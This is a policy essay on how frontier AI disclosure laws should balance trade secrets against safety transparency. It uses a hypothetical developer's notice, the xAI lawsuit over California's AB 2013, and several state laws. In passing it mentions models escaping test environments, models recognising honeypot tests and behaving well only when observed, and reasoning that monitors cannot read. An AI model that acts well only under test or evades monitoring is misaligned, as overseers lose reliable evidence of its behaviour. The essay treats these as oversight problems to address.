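**Architecture.** Six companies in the index, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for basic information about their models. Companies that release a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can't hide its size, because anyone can count them. A rival that learns Norwick's parameter count knows roughly how large a model to build, but still has to work out how to make it good. The count is also of little use in judging whether the model is safe. An unusual design can matter more for safety, for instance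 if the model no longer does its reasoning in readable text that a monitor could check.

**Training methods.** *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) includes knowledge of what does not work in its list of possible trade secrets. This knowledge can be expensive to acquire. IBM spent $2 million of its $10 million for Granite on finding good training settings, work that a rival with the answers could have skipped. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, spent roughly the same share of its $7–8 million on research and development. These are small models and the companies' own estimates, so the share could be very different at the frontier.

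A few facts about training matter for safety but reveal little about the method. For example, METR's questions led Anthropic to issue a correction about training pressure on its model's written reasoning. Norwick could say whether it had applied such pressure without describing the rest of its training.

**Data.** Norwick might say in a broad summary that it trained its model on web pages, licensed books and computer code, as most of its rivals do. The proportions and cleaning methods are more valuable, because small changes in them can affect the model's quality. A safety researcher would mainly want to know whether Norwick removed dangerous material, such as instructions for growing a pathogen, and how it checked. An attacker might use a full list of websites to choose where to plant misleading text for the next model to learn.

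**Compute.** Most of the companies that disclosed their computing supplier said they used their own machines. Only IBM and Writer disclosed how much compute the final run used. As in Norwick's earlier example, outsiders can often estimate the total, and the increase over the previous model matters most for safety.

Developers may want to keep their plans secret, though a release date is sensitive only until the launch. Hattingh argues that the fact that a developer is pursuing or has achieved a capability could itself be a trade secret. That claim is harder to accept for a dangerous capability than for an ordinary one, such as better help with spreadsheets. Nine companies in the index had published some sort of plan for future models or products, so they evidently see some value in publicity too.

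**Test results and safeguards.** Developers publish results that make a model look capable more readily than results about its risks, and Wan and colleagues suggest that fear of lawsuits is one reason. Eight companies described the safeguards they had applied to the model, but only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evidence of how well those safeguards worked. Norwick could report that its filter stopped 4,900 of 5,000 dangerous requests and describe the kinds it missed. It should keep the 100 successful requests private, at least until it has fixed the filter, because an attacker could copy them.

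A rival gains little from learning that Norwick's model broke out of a test environment in March, beyond something to mention in sales pitches. An attacker could use the technical details if the vulnerability is still open. Once it is fixed, that reason for secrecy mostly disappears, but the incident may still be the best available evidence of how the model behaves.

### Commercial grounds and security grounds

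The law should treat OpenAI's two reasons for withholding information about GPT-4, competition and safety, differently. Norwick loses money if rivals copy its training method, but a legislature can decide that the public benefit of disclosure is worth that loss, and after *Monsanto* it can compensate the developer if necessary. If a criminal uses a published weakness to get past Norwick's safeguards, other people may be hurt. Paying Norwick would not help them, and disclosure would have caused the kind of harm the notice was meant to prevent.

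Hattingh proposes a rule under which a developer could not cite trade secrecy to withhold what the public needs to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risks, but could still withhold details on grounds such as public safety or national security.

Under such a rule, developers would have a reason to label commercial secrets as security secrets. METR found no disguised commercial secrets among Anthropic's five redactions in 2026, but Anthropic had little reason to disguise any, because it was publishing the report on its own terms. A regulator could test a security claim by asking what new things an attacker could do if he knew the fact. Norwick would have a good answer for the settings of its intrusion alarms but would struggle to give one for the total compute.

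Developers can apparently publish more about their security measures than they used to. Of 16 companies that had promised the Biden administration they would protect their models from theft, 11 had published nothing by the end of 2024 about how they were doing so. A year later, eight of the 13 companies in the index had described their measures, some of them because the index team had asked. The eight included Anthropic and Google, which had both cited security as a reason for silence on other questions. Wan and colleagues think publishing this much detail weakens security little, if at all. That seems right for statements such as "we limit which employees can copy the weights", but it wouldn't be right for a network diagram.

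Developers may also want secrecy because they fear being sued. Wan and colleagues point out that copyright cases discourage companies from describing their training data, and Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. If a publisher found its books in Norwick's data and sued, the cost to Norwick wouldn't come from a competitor copying its methods, so the risk of such a lawsuit is a poor reason to call the data a trade secret. But a list of the books in the data could also help a rival, so Norwick might have a valid commercial claim even if its lawyers were mainly worried about copyright.

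Developers have raised the commercial objection with the federal government too. According to Martinez's article on AI disclosure rules in the *American University Business Law Review*, Anthropic told a Commerce Department agency in 2023 that audits, particularly by third parties, could expose trade secrets and private data. The department proposed mandatory reports on large models and computing clusters the following year. Anthropic's objection is weaker against a report that only officials read than against an audit by an outside firm, though officials can also leak information.

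### xAI's suit over training data

The main court test so far concerns California's AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026. The law requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data covering at least 12 topics, including who owns the datasets, roughly how much data they contain, whether the developer bought or licensed any of it, and how the developer cleaned it.

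xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued three days before the law took effect. According to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), it argued that its datasets and the way it used them were trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public". In its view the law took this property without compensation, forced the company to speak, and was too vague to follow. The day after filing the suit, xAI published a short summary that it said revealed no trade secrets.

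In March 2026, Judge Bernal of the federal district court refused to block the law while the case continued. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he accepted that a dataset could in theory be a trade secret. But xAI had mostly described AI companies in general, and conceded that "many AI companies will have overlap in the datasets they use". It had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive.

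EPA makes a similar demand of chemical makers. xAI can still supply the details, under seal if necessary, as the case goes on.

xAI came closer to winning on free speech, where Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" that it would succeed. He treated the summary as commercial speech because it helps customers choose between AI products, so he applied a less demanding test than xAI wanted. He also distinguished duties to inform the public from duties to report to the government, and placed AB 2013 in the first group. A notice that goes only to a regulator would therefore probably raise fewer free speech problems than a rule requiring the developer to publish a summary.

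Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that the order found only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, not that the law was constitutional. xAI appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, 2026). The Knight Institute at Columbia University filed a brief defending disclosure, *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), which argues that the companies control nearly all the information about how their systems work.

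The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on November 18, 2026. The judges seemed sceptical of xAI's case and mentioned recent rulings on drug prices and climate change, according to *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026). They had not published a decision ten days later, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

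According to Mayer Brown's *U.S. Court Of Appeals For The Ninth Circuit Issues Ruling* (2026), the climate ruling from earlier that month let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but blocked rules on supply chain emissions and on reports about climate-related financial risk. Facts about a developer's own training data seem closer to the reports the court allowed, while a public forecast of catastrophic risk from a model might be closer to those it blocked. The free speech argument could therefore matter more for safety reports than for the data summaries that started the case.

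Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports a similar concern among legal experts. A broad ruling for xAI on free speech could endanger the AI safety disclosure laws in California, Illinois and New York. A ruling that the summary required by AB 2013 destroys trade secrets might invalidate that law but would probably do less damage to others.

xAI's trade secret argument is weaker for a broad summary than for a detailed one. The company itself has completed the European Union's form, and its rivals have complied with the California law, as Hattingh notes in a commentary on the case. None of this proves that detailed disclosure would be harmless. PPC Land's account suggests that how much detail AB 2013 requires is itself part of the dispute, since xAI said that full compliance would expose more than its short summary had.

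### Secrets that belong to someone else

Some of the secrets in Norwick's notice would belong to other companies. Suppose Norwick licenses articles from a medical publisher, rents chips from a cloud provider and hires a biosecurity laboratory that has written its own tests, all under non-disclosure agreements. The publisher wants to hide its price from the next customer, the cloud provider wants to hide the layout of its data centre, and the laboratory wants to keep its tests secret so that it can sell them to Norwick's rivals.

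Martinez examines this problem under SB 53, a 2025 California law on frontier AI safety. The law lets a developer remove its own trade secrets from published documents, along with anything that another law requires it to protect, but doesn't mention third parties' trade secrets. Norwick may break its contracts if it removes too little, and the state may penalise it if it removes too much. Martinez also reads the law as allowing no redactions in documents that go only to the government, such as summaries of internal risk assessments, which could contain the laboratory's material.

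Non-disclosure agreements usually allow disclosures required by law. But some disclosures under SB 53 are optional, and Martinez warns that the usual exception may not cover them. She advises developers to explicitly allow AI safety disclosures in their contracts, and perhaps to promise to notify the other party before making one.

A notice law could avoid much of this trouble by stating exactly what a developer must file and publish, because a clear legal duty is more likely to fall within the contract's exception. The law also shouldn't allow a private contract to determine what the public can learn. Otherwise Norwick could hire the laboratory on terms that forbid either side to publish a bad result, then tell the regulator that the contract prevented publication.

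The transparency index is more lenient, generally giving a company the point if a contract forbids disclosure and the company explains the restriction. That is a reasonable way for an index to avoid penalizing companies for their suppliers' terms. It would be a poor rule for safety results, but it could work for the publisher's price, from which the public would learn almost nothing about risk.

The third party may be the only one who can defend the confidentiality claim, because Norwick knows what the biosecurity tests contain but not what they are worth to the laboratory's competitors. A chemical buyer has a similar difficulty when it knows only the code number of its supplier's secret ingredient. The regulator could ask the secret's owner directly for its reasons, but Norwick would first have to identify the owner.

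### Does publishing a test spoil it?

Developers have a better argument for keeping their safety tests secret than for hiding the results. If Norwick publishes its questions and answers, they may end up in the training data of later models. A model could then give the right answers from memory, and a good score would mean little. Developers could also train a model to pass the published questions without making it safer in other situations.

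This is a good argument for withholding the questions but a weaker one for withholding the method. Norwick can say what risk it was testing for, how many questions it asked, who wrote them, how it marked the answers and what score would have worried it. Readers need this because small choices, such as the wording of a prompt, can change a result considerably. Wan and colleagues therefore gave credit for reproducible tests only to companies that published their code and prompts. AI21 Labs and IBM did so for capability tests, and only IBM did so for risk tests.

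Norwick could also publish a random sample of its questions, say 20 out of 200. A year later, a new model answers 18 of the published questions correctly (90%) but only 108 of the other 180 (60%). If the model's true success rate were 60% on both groups, it would get at least 18 of the 20 right only about once in 280 attempts. The published questions have probably leaked into its training data, and the hidden ones are still usable for testing.

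Publishing the questions also can't invalidate the result in Norwick's notice, because that test is already finished. Publication harms future tests, so a developer could keep its questions secret while it is still using them and release them when it replaces them. Outsiders could then examine the old test, which is better than nothing but too late for a decision on the current model.

Even if the test questions stay secret, Norwick itself could still have trained on them, by accident or to get a better score. It has the questions and the strongest reason to want a good result. Norwick could search its training data for the questions and report how much overlap it found, without publishing the questions. None of the 13 companies in the index disclosed this overlap, even for capability tests. Developers who say they are worried about spoiled tests should find this check easy to support. A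 regulator could go further and keep some questions secret from the developer as well.

For some tests, the method is sensitive as well as the questions. Suppose Norwick leaves a fake password where its model can find it, to see whether the model will use it without permission. If later models learn about this trick from a published report, they may recognise the test and behave well only because they are being tested. Norwick could tell the public that it had tested whether the model misuses access, and show a vetted reviewer the method.

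A developer may also have a commercial reason to hide a test. Hattingh imagines a new, efficient procedure that a competitor could copy once it learned the basic idea, so the developer might redact the whole description. According to Martinez, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, suggested in 2025 that proprietary datasets for biological safety tests should remain private for commercial reasons. But a rival that copied a better safety test would presumably test its own models better. The developer would lose an advantage and the public would be safer, so this is one of the weaker commercial claims in a notice.

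Biological tests can contain dangerous information as well. A question about how to make a virus spread more easily may be harmful to publish even if no model ever sees it, especially if the answer is included. The danger remains after the developer stops using the test, so these questions may need to stay secret long after ordinary ones become public.

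## Writing confidentiality rules for a frontier AI notice

Three American states have passed frontier AI laws with confidentiality rules that could be reused in a notice law, though none requires a developer to file a notice and then wait. California's SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the main duties in Illinois's law begin a year later. All three cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, like the one in the hypothetical Norwick AI notice. Their heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

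### What current laws keep secret

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk. This means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. By the time the developer releases a new model, it must also publish a report summarising its risk assessments and their results.

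The developer decides what to redact from these documents. It may redact what is "necessary to protect" its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe each redaction and give the reason, as far as it can without revealing the secret. It must also keep the full text for five years, but the law doesn't require it to show that text to anyone.

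Developers report separately on models they use only inside the company, by sending California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use, normally every three months. Only staff with "a specific need to know" may read these summaries, and the state's public records law doesn't apply to them. The legislature justified this exemption by the danger disclosure would pose to public safety and incident response, and didn't mention trade secrets. But the exemption covers the whole summary, including any harmless passages, much as section 7A(h) covers a whole merger filing.

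New York amended its law in March 2026. Developers there may redact on the same grounds and must also justify their redactions where possible, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* seems to contain a drafting error. It exempts internal-use reports made under section 1421 from the public records law, but section 1422 requires those reports. A court would probably read the exemption as the drafters intended, though a requester could argue otherwise.

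New York's regulator has more room to act than California's. It can write rules, and the Act lets it consider requiring developers to submit their frameworks. It could perhaps use that power to demand unredacted copies. It will also publish a list of the large developers that have registered.

Illinois passed its law in July 2026 and went further than the other two states by requiring an independent audit every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). California had considered audits too, but legislators dropped a requirement that would have started in 2030 (CalMatters, *SB 53*, 2025). A committee analysis called the remaining bill "very light-touch" (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, 2025).

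The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets the auditor read the unredacted text of everything the developer publishes under the law. The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. Since the audit covers the section that contains the redaction rule, the auditor could report that a redaction was unnecessary. But the developer then redacts the auditor's report before sending it to the state and publishing it. The Act exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from public records requests, although the section on audits gives officials only redacted ones.

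The European Union's regulator receives much more information. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the European Commission, national authorities and others who apply the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and must keep it secure and delete it when they no longer need it. Under the voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, developers of the most capable models give the Commission's AI Office their full safety framework and a report on each model. These developers publish summaries only when needed to assess or reduce serious risks, and may remove sensitive commercial information from them.

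| Law | Who gets the unredacted safety documents | Who checks the redactions | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Nobody outside the developer, by default | Nobody, unless the attorney general investigates | A redacted framework and model reports |
| New York | Nobody outside the developer, by default | Nobody, unless the attorney general investigates or the regulator writes new rules | The same, and a list of registered developers |
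| Illinois | A private auditor, from 2028 | The auditor, as part of a wider audit | The same, and a redacted audit report |
| European Union | The AI Office, from developers that follow the Code | The AI Office could | Summaries, in some cases |

A notice law must give the regulator the whole file so it can decide whether to object, and give the public enough of the file to judge that decision.

### Redactions and omissions

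Companies were still working out how to protect their trade secrets under SB 53 almost seven weeks before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025). Anthropic announced its framework in December 2025 in *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025). The best-documented redactions so far are the five passages Anthropic removed from its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic chose to show METR the full text, which is the only reason outsiders know the redactions were reasonable.

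Counting the redactions in published frameworks would not reveal how much developers are hiding, because they can also leave information out. SB 53 requires a description of how the developer "approaches" ten topics, and summaries of its assessments. Norwick can therefore hide a test method by writing a more general description, which it would not have to justify as it would a redaction. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* points out that neither law explicitly requires any particular test, so a reader may not know what to look for.

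### Hattingh's two remedies

In September 2025, before any of the bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan had become law, Hattingh objected that a developer could redact whatever it considered necessary and nobody had to check its judgment. Firms can often argue that a fact is a trade secret, and a court usually settles the question only if someone sues, so the developer's view prevails until then. He doubted that private auditors, whom developers choose and who have many other things to check, would have the interest or expertise to assess these claims.

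The final laws did little to address his point. New York's bill would have let the attorney general and the state's homeland security division request the unredacted text, but the amended Act has no such clause.

There are few ways to test whether a redaction is justified. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer that fails to publish a compliant document, and an unnecessary redaction arguably makes a document noncompliant. SB 53 also protects safety employees who report violations to the attorney general. But without such a report, the attorney general would have little reason to suspect one redaction more than another.

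Some facts are both real trade secrets and essential to safety, so even an honest redaction can leave readers unable to understand a risk. Hattingh's first remedy is therefore the limit on commercial secrecy described earlier, which would bar developers from withholding what the public needs to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risk. As precedents, Hattingh cites a California statute that denies trade secret protection to certain health and safety data, and a proposed federal AI liability bill that would let developers redact trade secrets only if those secrets were unrelated to safety.

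His second remedy is a way to contest claims:

1. The developer sends the attorney general its redactions and its reasons for them.
2. The attorney general evaluates them.
3. If the attorney general disagrees, the developer can respond and suggest another way to give the public the information.
4. The developer or the state releases the corrected document.

The main argument against the first remedy is that nobody knows what "reasonably inform" means. Norwick might think a sentence on its safety tests is enough, while a campaign group might want the test records. Hattingh accepts that people will disagree, but replies that legislators can't list every important fact in advance. But they can name some items that must always be public and others, such as model weights, that never have to be.

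Developers could also challenge the rule in court. Hattingh thought free speech claims would be manageable if the law required only factual disclosures about safety. The Ninth Circuit's climate ruling makes that less certain for risk forecasts, though test results still seem to count as factual.

The takings argument can be made both for and against broad confidentiality. Hattingh warns that if developers can redact every trade secret now, a later limit on redaction could be a taking. This risk seems real but modest. California has permitted developers to keep secrets out of certain publications, which is weaker than the promise Monsanto received when it gave its data to EPA. A later law could also apply only to new models, so that developers would know about the limit before they file.

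Critics of the second remedy can object that an attorney general has few AI specialists, may want to look tough on an unpopular company, and can't take back a secret released by mistake. These are good reasons to give the job to a technical regulator, an option Hattingh allows for, and to let a court intervene before disclosure, but they give less support to letting the developer judge its own claims.

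Hattingh considers the first remedy more important because it sets expectations early, but he concedes that it may change little without the second. Under a notice law, the regulator already has to read the whole file, so checking the claims adds much less work than it would under SB 53.

### Draft terms for a 60-day notice

Suppose a legislature creates a notice with a 60-day waiting period. Norwick files a full version and a public copy, and numbers each item it wants to keep secret. It must say whether its reason for withholding each item is commercial or security-related.

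The draft uses three kinds of proof. For information that is nearly always valuable, an officer certifies that Norwick keeps it secret and that it isn't already public. For other commercial claims, Norwick must show that disclosure would probably cause substantial competitive harm. For security claims, it must explain what an attacker could do with the information that they couldn't already do.

| Field | Default | Proof needed for secrecy | Public form | Expiry | Who may see the original |
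|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's name and filing date | Open | Not available | In full | None | Everyone |
| Model name, release date and product plans | Secret | Certificate | A blank | Launch or public announcement | Regulator's staff |
| Architecture and size | Secret | Certificate | A short description, including whether the model reasons in readable text | 3 years, renewable | Named staff and vetted reviewers |
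| Training methods | Secret | Certificate | Answers to a fixed list of safety questions | 5 years, renewable | Named staff and vetted reviewers |
| Training data | Open | Competitive harm | Types of source, and how the developer removed dangerous material | 3 years, renewable | Staff and vetted reviewers |
| Training compute | Open | Competitive harm | Ratio to the last fully tested model, to the nearest half | 2 years | Staff and vetted reviewers |
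| Safety test methods | Open | A spoiled test or help to an attacker | Purpose, number of questions, marking and pass mark | When the developer retires the test; review every 5 years if the content is dangerous | Staff and vetted reviewers, on site if the content is dangerous |
| Safety test results | Open | Help to an attacker, for working attacks only | A numbered list of every test and its result | When the developer fixes the weakness | Staff and vetted reviewers |
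| Safeguards and security measures | Open | Help to an attacker, for exact settings only | A general description and measured success rates | When the developer replaces the setting | Named staff and vetted reviewers, on site |
| Incidents | Open | Help to an attacker, while the weakness remains | What happened, the harm and the response | When the developer fixes the weakness; review every 90 days | Staff, vetted reviewers and agencies responding to the incident |

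Suppose Norwick claims that its exact compute figure, 4 × 10²⁶ operations, is confidential. A rival can already estimate 3.5 × 10²⁶ from the newspaper report in the earlier example, so Norwick would struggle to show that publishing the exact figure would do much further harm. The regulator would probably reject the claim and publish the figure. Norwick would have a much better case for keeping the exact mix of its training data confidential.

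Hattingh's limit applies to every commercial claim, but a regulator needs a more definite version. If the regulator relied on a fact in deciding not to object, the public copy must include that fact in some form, perhaps as a range or a ratio. For example, if the regulator trusted old safety tests because the new model was only slightly larger, it couldn't withhold the size increase. This rule wouldn't cover facts that the regulator should have considered but didn't, so outsiders could petition for the release of a specific item.

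When the secret belongs to somebody else, such as the biosecurity laboratory that wrote Norwick's tests, the owner gets ten days to supply the proof. A contract between the two companies can't make a test result secret.

Outside reviewers should indicate wherever private evidence affected their conclusions, as METR tries to do in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. The public can then see which parts of a review it has to take on trust.

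The timetable lets the public copy improve while there is still time to comment on it:

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Norwick files the notice, the public copy and its reasons |
| 5 | The regulator posts the public copy, with every claimed item still hidden |
| 20 | The regulator decides every claim |
| 30 | Items with rejected claims become public, unless Norwick has asked a court to stop it |
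| 50 | Public comments close |
| 60 | The regulator objects, or publishes its reasons for not objecting |

Norwick gets ten days' warning before disclosure, compared with 30 under TSCA. That is a short time, but its lawyers have already written most of their argument. If Norwick goes to court, the item stays confidential until a judge rules, but vetted reviewers can still read it and the waiting period continues.

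If the regulator decides a confidentiality claim late, the waiting period grows by the same number of days, up to 30. Otherwise a backlog would leave more of the file secret when the model is released, as it can at EPA. Developers will dislike this rule, and a hostile regulator could abuse it, so it needs a cap.

### How much work the claims would take

If developers filed 20 notices a year with 15 claims each, a new AI regulator would have 300 claims to decide. EPA recently closed about 1,400 cases in six months, or roughly 2,800 a year, and one case can contain several claims. The AI regulator would therefore have at most about a ninth as many decisions to make. Each claim might be harder to decide, though, because the regulator would have no equivalent of EPA's decades of earlier rulings.

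The estimate below assumes that 12 of the 15 claims in a notice are straightforward and three are difficult. The hours are guesses because nobody has run this system.

| Task | Hours per notice | Hours per year |
|---|---|---|
| 12 straightforward claims, at 6 hours each | 72 | 1,440 |
| 3 difficult claims, at 30 hours each | 90 | 1,800 |
| Checking the public copy and comparing it with older filings | 40 | 800 |
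| Total | 202 | 4,040 |

If one person works 1,600 hours a year, the annual total would take about two and a half people. If developers filed 60 notices instead of 20, the work would take between seven and eight.

The average is misleading, however, because AI companies often release models close together. One reviewer working seven hours a day can do 98 hours of work in the 14 or so working days before day 20. The claims in a single notice take 162 hours to review, so two reviewers can handle them. If four developers file in the same week, the claims take 648 hours, and the regulator needs seven reviewers.

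Seven people at $250,000 each, including overheads, would cost $1.75 million a year, or $87,500 per notice. That is less than 0.02% of the $556 million cost of Norwick's training run. The regulator could recover it from developers, as New York and Illinois plan to do with their own costs, so money is not a good reason to leave claims unchecked. Hiring may be harder. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) predicts a shortage of qualified auditors in Illinois, and the regulator would be competing for some of the same people.

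### Too few filers to hide among

The state laws rely on aggregation in their public incident reports. California's first annual report is due in 2027, New York's in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029, and each must anonymize the incidents. But SB 53 counts only very serious events, such as a loss of control that injures someone. If the report mentions one such event and newspapers have covered an injury at Norwick, readers will know which company was involved. The reports must also omit anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets, so officials may publish little more than the number of incidents.

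The draft avoids this problem by not promising anonymity. Norwick's incidents appear under its name in its own public copy. Norwick loses some privacy, but its rivals learn little they can use, and readers can connect each incident to the right model.

Anonymity is more useful for near misses that no law requires a developer to report. The regulator could accept those in confidence and publish a general lesson, such as "check that test environments can't reach the internet", without dates or numbers. It would have to wait to publish until several developers could plausibly have been the source, perhaps for a year or more.

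### Theft from the regulator

A regulator that stores every developer's notice is a better target for spies than any one developer. A spy who broke in could compare five companies' training methods and learn which ideas had failed at all of them. SB 53 limits who may read internal-use reports, which helps against careless staff but does little against a government that can hack the server.

A regulator protects confidential information most reliably by collecting less of it. Under the draft, the regulator's staff and vetted reviewers can read exact security settings and dangerous test questions at Norwick's offices. Instead of filing these documents, Norwick files a hash of each one, a short code computed from the document's contents. If Norwick later produces a different version, the hashes won't match.

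This also reduces a conflict between security and accountability. Article 78's duty to delete data protects developers, but no one can use a deleted file to study an old decision. Under the draft, the regulator can delete its copy of the sensitive parts and keep the hash, while Norwick must keep the originals for ten years. SB 53's five-year retention period would be too short if a renewed claim could last longer.

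On-site inspection gives Norwick some control over the regulator's work. Norwick could delay opening the room, or limit what reviewers write down, as Illinois lets developers do with auditors. The regulator should set the rules for access and note-taking itself, and stop the 60-day clock whenever Norwick fails to provide access. It also needs its own copy of the test results and a record of any fact it relied on, or a court might have nothing to review.

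### Developers who write less

If safety results are always public, Norwick has a reason not to produce embarrassing ones. It might skip a test, stop a test early, or tell its staff to discuss the results by phone. Hattingh defends his public interest limit partly by pointing out that developers would keep considerable freedom over what to put in their frameworks and how to phrase it. That freedom makes the rule less burdensome, but a developer could also use it to avoid the rule.

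The form should require certain tests and ask specific questions, such as whether the developer trained the model on its written reasoning. An officer should certify that the list of tests includes every safety test the developer began on the model or an earlier version, even those it later abandoned. The regulator can then check this certificate against computer logs. The civil fine for knowingly leaving out a test should be much larger than the fine for a weak secrecy claim, because an omitted test is harder to find.

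These rules can't make Norwick's team curious about new dangers, and a team that worries about publicity may never invent the test that would reveal one. One compromise is to let the public copy give, for the first year, only the purpose and a one-line result of any exploratory test beyond the required ones. The public would learn less about those tests at first, but developers might run some that they would otherwise avoid. The exception would not apply if the regulator relied on the test or if the result showed a serious danger.

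### A model that changes during the wait

Norwick may want to keep improving its model during the sixty days after it files. SB 53 requires a new report for a "substantially modified" model, but lets the developer explain in its own framework how it decides when a change is large enough. Under a notice law, the same approach would let Norwick file early, with a half-finished model, and then release a quite different one.

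The draft requires an update within three days if Norwick adds more than 5% to the training compute, removes a safeguard, or gets a clearly worse result on any safety test. Suppose that on day 40 it has trained the model for a further 3 × 10²⁵ operations, an increase of 7.5%. Its filter now stops 4,800 of 5,000 dangerous requests instead of 4,900, so its success rate has fallen only from 98% to 96%, but twice as many dangerous requests get through. The regulator extends the wait by 20 days, to day 80, and reopens public comments.

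If the update affects two of Norwick's 15 secrecy claims, staff need to reconsider only those two. Reviewing all 15 again would waste their time and give Norwick a reason to hide small changes.

The update can also reveal a secret, because a rival can compare the old and new public copies. The previous model took 2 × 10²⁶ operations, so the extra training raises the ratio from 2 to 2.15. Anyone who knew the previous figure and saw both ratios could calculate the size of the late training run. The ratio stays at 2 if it is rounded to the nearest half. If the regulator has already published the exact figure, as it probably would in Norwick's case, it has to decide whether to update that figure. Either way, the public copy should include a dated note that Norwick trained the model further and that its filter got worse.

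To catch changes that Norwick doesn't report, the regulator can record a hash of the model's weights and check it again at release. Even a harmless correction will alter the hash, so a mismatch is only a reason to ask what changed. The hash won't detect filters or instructions added outside the model, so the regulator would have to record those separately.
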